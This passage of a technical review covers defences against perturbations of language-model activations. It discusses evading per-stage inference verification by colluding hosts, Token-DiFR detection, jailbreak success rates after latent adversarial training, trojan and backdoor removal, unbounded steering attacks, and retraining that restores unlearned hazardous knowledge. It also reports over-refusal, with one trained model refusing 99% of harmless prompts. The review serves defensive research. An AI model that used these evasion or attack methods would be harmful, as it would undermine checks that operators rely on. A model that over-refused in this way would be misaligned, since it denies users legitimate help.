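A fingerprint of the last layer records the accumulated deviation, so dividing a perturbation into small steps doesn't protect it there. Spreading could help if the network is split across hosts and a verifier checks each stage separately, starting from the activations that stage received. Suppose 16 colluding hosts each add an aligned change of 0.5%, small enough to pass as hardware noise. If nothing weakens these changes, they add up to about 8%, while honest errors of the same size in unrelated directions add up to about 2%. The separate checks might miss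 this difference, which a check of the whole computation would reveal.

Fingerprints also can't prove that the text came from a correct run. Karvonen and colleagues explain that they show only that a correct run could have produced the reported activations from that text. Their second method, Token-DiFR, checks the text itself. The provider and verifier share the random seed used to sample each token, so an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's more than 98% of the time. When a token differs, the method measures how much higher the verifier's model scored its own token than the provider's. This check depends only on how the perturbation changes the output, so it doesn't matter which layers the attacker perturbed.

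The reported tests of these methods cover wrong models, altered prompts, reduced precision and sampling errors, but not injected vectors, so their sensitivity to an injected vector has to be inferred. Token-DiFR should easily catch a perturbation that changes much of an answer, but one that changes a few important words could be harder to detect.

Averaging over tokens has the same weakness as summing over layers. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that, on 1% of tokens, picked at random from the model's top candidates regardless of their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not distinguish the mildest version, with two candidates, from honest runs on different hardware, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large deviations could. The researchers recommend running several simple detectors in parallel, each tuned to a different kind of failure.

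## Does training against multi-layer perturbations protect a model?

A developer can train a model to behave well despite perturbations instead of trying to detect them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does this by attacking the model's hidden activations during training. The attack is part of the training program, so the developer decides which layers to perturb and how large the perturbations can be.

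### One training step

As before, f is the part of the model before the perturbation, g is the part after it, and y is the desired answer to prompt x. LAT looks for the weights that

minimise the average over examples of [ the maximum of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

This is a min-max problem, with an attack inside and training outside. No exact solution is feasible for a large model, so LAT alternates between the two parts:

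1. Take a batch of prompts with desired answers.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use PGD to find perturbations within the budget that raise the loss as much as possible.
3. Keep those perturbations in place and update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

To see what the weight update achieves, suppose a model refuses a request when the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ is high. With activation (2, 1) and weights (1, 2), the score is 4. Perturbing the activation by a vector of length 1 can lower the score by at most the length of the weight vector, √5, to about 1.8. If training changes the weights to (1.6, 0.8), the ordinary score is still 4, but the weight vector, which is the score's gradient, is shorter, so the worst perturbation lowers the score only to about 2.2.

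When the attack covers several layers, the type of budget determines which gradients the training reduces. For small perturbations, with Gₗ for the gradient norm at layer l, the loss under the worst attack is roughly

- L + c(G₁ + … + Gₖ) with a cap of c at each layer,
- L + ε√(G₁² + … + Gₖ²) with a joint budget,
- L + ε × (largest Gₗ) with a sum-of-norms budget.

In the earlier example with invented gradient norms of 12, 4 and 3, suppose a weight update could lower the late layer's norm from 3 to 2. With caps, this would reduce the worst-case loss by c, as much as the same reduction at the early layer would. With a joint budget, the loss would fall by only about 0.19ε, and with a sum-of-norms budget it would not change. Caps therefore push training to harden every perturbed layer, including the less sensitive ones, while a sum-of-norms budget pushes it to harden the most sensitive layer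 first.

### From image classifiers to language models

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* that small perturbations of the hidden layers still fooled image classifiers that had learned to withstand perturbed images. They then trained the classifiers for a few more epochs on both perturbed images and perturbed activations at one hidden layer.

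On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy on adversarially perturbed images to 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after the same amount of extra training on perturbed images alone. Training with Gaussian noise in the hidden layer instead gave 47.0%, so the benefit came from choosing the perturbations adversarially. Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.8%, but on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes it fell from 91.8% to 89.9%.

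These results come from the best layer for each dataset. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Kumari and colleagues picked one of four layers at random at each training step, and accuracy under attack was 53.5%, almost as high as with the best single layer. Each step perturbed only one layer, so covering four layers did not make the perturbation larger.

Casper and colleagues applied LAT to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They perturbed one fairly early layer, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Their attack was untargeted, meaning it pushed the model away from the desired answer rather than toward a particular bad one.

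To test whether LAT removes problems that the developer doesn't know about, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in the Llama model and then trained it on data without the triggers. With one dataset, LAT weakened the trojans more than perturbing the input embeddings did, but with another it weakened the same trojans less. With some settings, either method made a trojan stronger. The researchers found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and harder to configure than training on input perturbations, and did not test jailbreaks.

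### Targeted training at four layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a specific target. For each harmful prompt they had a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attack now solves

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ,

which makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The weight update then trains the model to refuse anyway. Because the attack and the update use different answers, the perturbations cover only the prompt's tokens. Untargeted LAT did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

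In the jailbreak experiments, the attack perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate L2 cap at each layer. PGD optimised the four perturbations together. The researchers combined LAT with refusal training, which moves the model towards refusals and away from harmful answers, and embedding-space adversarial training, which does the same while perturbing the input embeddings.

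The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the trained models, the rates are averages over three training runs. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt and GCG search for strings to add to the prompt. Many-shot prompts contain a long series of example dialogues.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT |
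|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. The full combination did at least as well as refusal training alone on every attack. But the last column adds embedding attacks and LAT together, so the table does not show how much LAT contributed. The true success rates may also be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues read answers by hand and estimate that in some cases most of the successful attacks reported by the automatic judge were false positives.

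The experiments on Llama2-7B-chat do separate the two, because they include a model trained with refusal training and embedding attacks but no LAT. Adding LAT gave the best robustness on average and improved two of the three measures of general ability. The model with LAT also matched or beat R2D2, a defence that trains against GCG strings, on all but one measure. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many forward and backward passes as LAT, because searching for text is much slower than following gradients in activation space.

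The full combination used nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. It also lowered Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used targeted LAT to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers, this time perturbing layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They scored the answers of five backdoored models with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. With the trigger present, one model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after preference training with LAT added. The training data included harmful text similar to what the backdoors produced, an advantage that Casper and colleagues' method did not have.

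### Were four layers better than one?

Sheshadri and colleagues report that perturbing several layers, each with its own cap, typically worked better than perturbing one. After trying different choices, they settled on four evenly spaced layers. They present this as practical experience and give no figures for it alongside their main results.

The separate caps make the claim hard to interpret. With a cap of ε at each of four layers, the perturbations can have a joint norm of 2ε and a sum of norms of 4ε, whereas a single-layer attack with the same cap is limited to ε on both measures. The four-layer attack may therefore train the model better because it is stronger, not because it spans several layers. Comparing four layers at ε/2 each with one layer at ε could test this, since both attacks would have the same maximum joint norm. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a good perturbation size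 in every experiment. If that included the single-layer version, it could have used a larger cap, and the comparison would be fairer than it looks.

Spacing the layers out was not always best. RMU removes dangerous knowledge by scrambling the activations at one layer. Of the various combinations tried when adding LAT to RMU, perturbing the activations immediately before that layer worked best. In this case, the useful locations seem to depend on where the defence acts.

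*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) provides more detailed evidence. It introduces Latent Personality Alignment, which replaces LAT's harmful prompts with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The attack pushes the model to agree with each statement, and the training teaches it to disagree. Each training step runs 16 PGD iterations and then four weight updates, which change only a small adapter.

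The attack perturbs the embedding layer and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 within an L2 radius of 6. The description does not make clear whether 6 is the limit for each layer or for all five together.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, the researchers also restricted the attack to one site at a time. The trained model was most robust when the attack perturbed a layer between 8 and 16. Perturbing only the embeddings or only the last layers worked much less well. The researchers kept all five sites because that version became robust in fewer training steps. They give no numbers for these results, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

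In a second ablation, which bears on the budget problem, enlarging the training radius kept lowering the attack success rate, but with clearly diminishing returns beyond a radius of 1. If the same holds for single-layer training, separate limits at the five sites should make little difference at a radius of 6, even though they allow a joint norm 2.2 times as large. Something other than perturbation size would then have to explain the faster training. However, the radius test and the layer test may not have used the same measure, since the first concerns how low the success rate gets and the second how quickly it falls.

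Both ablations measure the trained model's robustness, which can differ from how large a perturbation an attacker needs. An attacker wants the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, while a developer wants training perturbations that produce robustness that generalizes. A layer that fails under a tiny perturbation no prompt could imitate would be an excellent target for an attacker with access to the activations, but it might be a poor place to train against jailbreaks. The success of training on layers 8 to 16 is therefore not evidence that an attacker should perturb those layers.

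### How low success rates can mislead

After 30 training steps, Latent Personality Alignment brought the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B to zero or nearly zero for direct requests and most of five jailbreak methods. It did this without harmful prompts and with about 75 times fewer examples than the standard LAT recipe, which used 4,947 harmful prompts. The results on Mistral-7B, after 8 steps and with no tuning for that model, are less complete but more informative:

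| Attack | Before training | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 33% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 81% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |

After training, asking directly worked more often than any of the five jailbreaks. This is strange because a jailbreak starts from the direct request and tries to improve on it. An attacker who saw GCG fail could leave out the added text and succeed on about a third of requests. The 3% is therefore one attack's success rate and understates what an attacker could achieve. Perhaps the trained model refuses text that looks unusual, which would stop the attacks that add odd strings but let through plain requests and PAIR's fluent rewrites.

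Another ablation raises a similar doubt. The researchers also trained the model on shuffled answers, on personality traits unrelated to safety, and on reversed answers, which taught it to agree with the undesirable statements. All of these eventually produced low attack success rates too, but severely damaged the model's general ability. Because a model that can no longer answer questions well also fails to answer harmful ones, the researchers compared the versions at the same attack success rate of 5%, where the intended version kept clearly more of its general ability than the others.

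A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. Standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic do not detect this, because their questions look innocent and even an overcautious model answers them. The researchers therefore used OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, on subjects such as cybersecurity, medicine and fiction about violence. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them. After Latent Personality Alignment it refused 66%, and after targeted LAT it refused 99%. The two trained models had similarly low attack success rates.

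By this measure, LAT made the model almost useless for legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. In contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after LAT. But their test was much easier. The original Llama-3 complied with every prompt in it, whereas the original Qwen refused more than half of the prompts in OR-Bench. The models and training runs also differed, and the 99% figure comes from researchers who were promoting an alternative to LAT. The Qwen result shows only that LAT can cause extreme over-refusal.

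Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used LAT as a baseline for their own defence, which steers the model while it runs without changing its weights. They compare the activations of the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that the jailbreak changes, and shift those features back. With fixed settings, the defence amounts to adding one vector at one middle layer, so it is itself an internal perturbation.

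They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters against twelve published jailbreaks. They measured utility as the average of scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. LAT and steering made Llama-3.1-8B about equally safe, but LAT reduced its utility markedly more. LAT made the other three models safer than steering could.

LAT fixes the balance between safety and utility during training, whereas an operator can adjust the steering strength later. Assogba and colleagues note that the comparison is inexact because LAT, trained by its published procedure, used about twice as much data. They did not vary which layers LAT perturbs, so their results measure the effect of LAT as a whole, not the effect of spreading its perturbations across layers.

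### Training on random perturbations

Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, the defence Gu and colleagues built after their Activation Steering Attack, needs less compute and has no inner search. They collected cases in which a random vector at some layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, then trained each model for 20 steps to give its original answer with a new random vector at the same layer. Each example perturbs only one layer, which varies between examples.

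The training harmed general ability, so the researchers averaged the trained weights with the original ones. They gave the trained weights the largest share, up to half, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original. The table shows the success rate of random perturbations at each model's most vulnerable layer.

| Model | Peak before | Peak after | Weight of the trained model |
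|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (base) | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

The two models that could use half of the trained weights without losing too much ability had the largest proportional improvements, and the model that could use only a tenth had the smallest. The limit on lost ability therefore seems to have determined much of how well the training protected each model.

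Results on two other sets of harmful requests were uneven. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI fell from 62.8% to 15.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate on AdvBench requests outside the training data fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%. Gu and colleagues do not specify whether they perturbed the models in these tests. They probably did, at least for Llama, since the unperturbed model rarely gave unsafe answers to AdvBench requests in their earlier experiments.

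More importantly, they trained and tested the models only on random perturbations. In their attack experiments, using the gradient doubled the peak success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model trained to withstand random directions may still fail in the few directions that an attacker could find using the gradient. Kumari and colleagues found that adding random noise to a hidden layer of their image classifiers during the extra training did not significantly improve accuracy on adversarial images.

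### Beyond the trained layers and budget

A model trained against perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 may face an attacker who perturbs layer 12. If layers passed perturbations on unchanged, as in the simplified model of the residual stream, training at layer 8 would cover this attack, because the same vector would have the same effect when added after either layer. Real layers amplify some directions and damp others, so matching the effect of a small change at layer 12 might require a change at layer 8 that exceeds the cap, or might be impossible. Spacing the trained layers evenly limits the number of layers over which such differences can build up.

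The available measurements suggest that training can also protect untrained layers. Kumari and colleagues trained one hidden layer of their classifiers and found that most of the others also became more robust. Gu and colleagues' peak is the highest rate at any layer, so a lower peak means that every layer of the trained model is less vulnerable than the most vulnerable layer was before training. But their training data already covered many layers, and neither study attacked several layers at once.

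An attacker can apply a larger total perturbation than the model saw in training without exceeding the cap at any layer. Suppose the developer trained with perturbations at four layers, each capped at ε, and the attacker perturbs all 32 layers by ε. No single change is larger than those in training, but the joint norm is 2.8 times as large and the sum of the norms is 8 times as large. If the perturbations reinforce one another, they push the activations far outside the region where the model learned to behave well. Training with a joint budget would not prevent this, but the developer could at least state the total perturbation that the model can be expected to withstand.

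Experiments with larger perturbations have had mixed results. Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier remained more accurate than the baseline across a range of attack sizes, but the attacks changed the image, not the activations. The radius ablation for Latent Personality Alignment varied perturbation size during training but did not test the trained model against larger perturbations.

The clearest failure in language models comes from Mishra and colleagues, who found that steering worked almost as often on a version of Llama-3-8B trained with LAT as on the standard version. The steering vectors may have been larger than the perturbations used in training, so LAT may still protect against perturbations of the size it was trained on. But it barely hinders an attacker who can write to the activations without a size limit.

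Such an attacker often has the weights too and can retrain the model, which LAT only partly protects against. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks, then retrained them on two examples for up to 20 iterations. On average, retraining recovered 74.7% of the test score lost by forgetting without LAT and 59.9% with it.

Casper and colleagues designed LAT for ordinary users, who can send only text, so its performance against prompts matters most. The results above show that known jailbreaks succeed much less often after LAT, but some prompts still work. Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama-3 model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, though some plainly worded prompts succeeded. In one example from the personality-trait paper, a jailbreak obtained detailed drug synthesis instructions from a version of Qwen3-8B trained with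 LAT, while the version trained on personality statements refused.

The second version has not been tested against an equally determined attack. GCG and AutoPrompt optimised their text against the finished model, but nobody designed an attack around the personality statements themselves. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.
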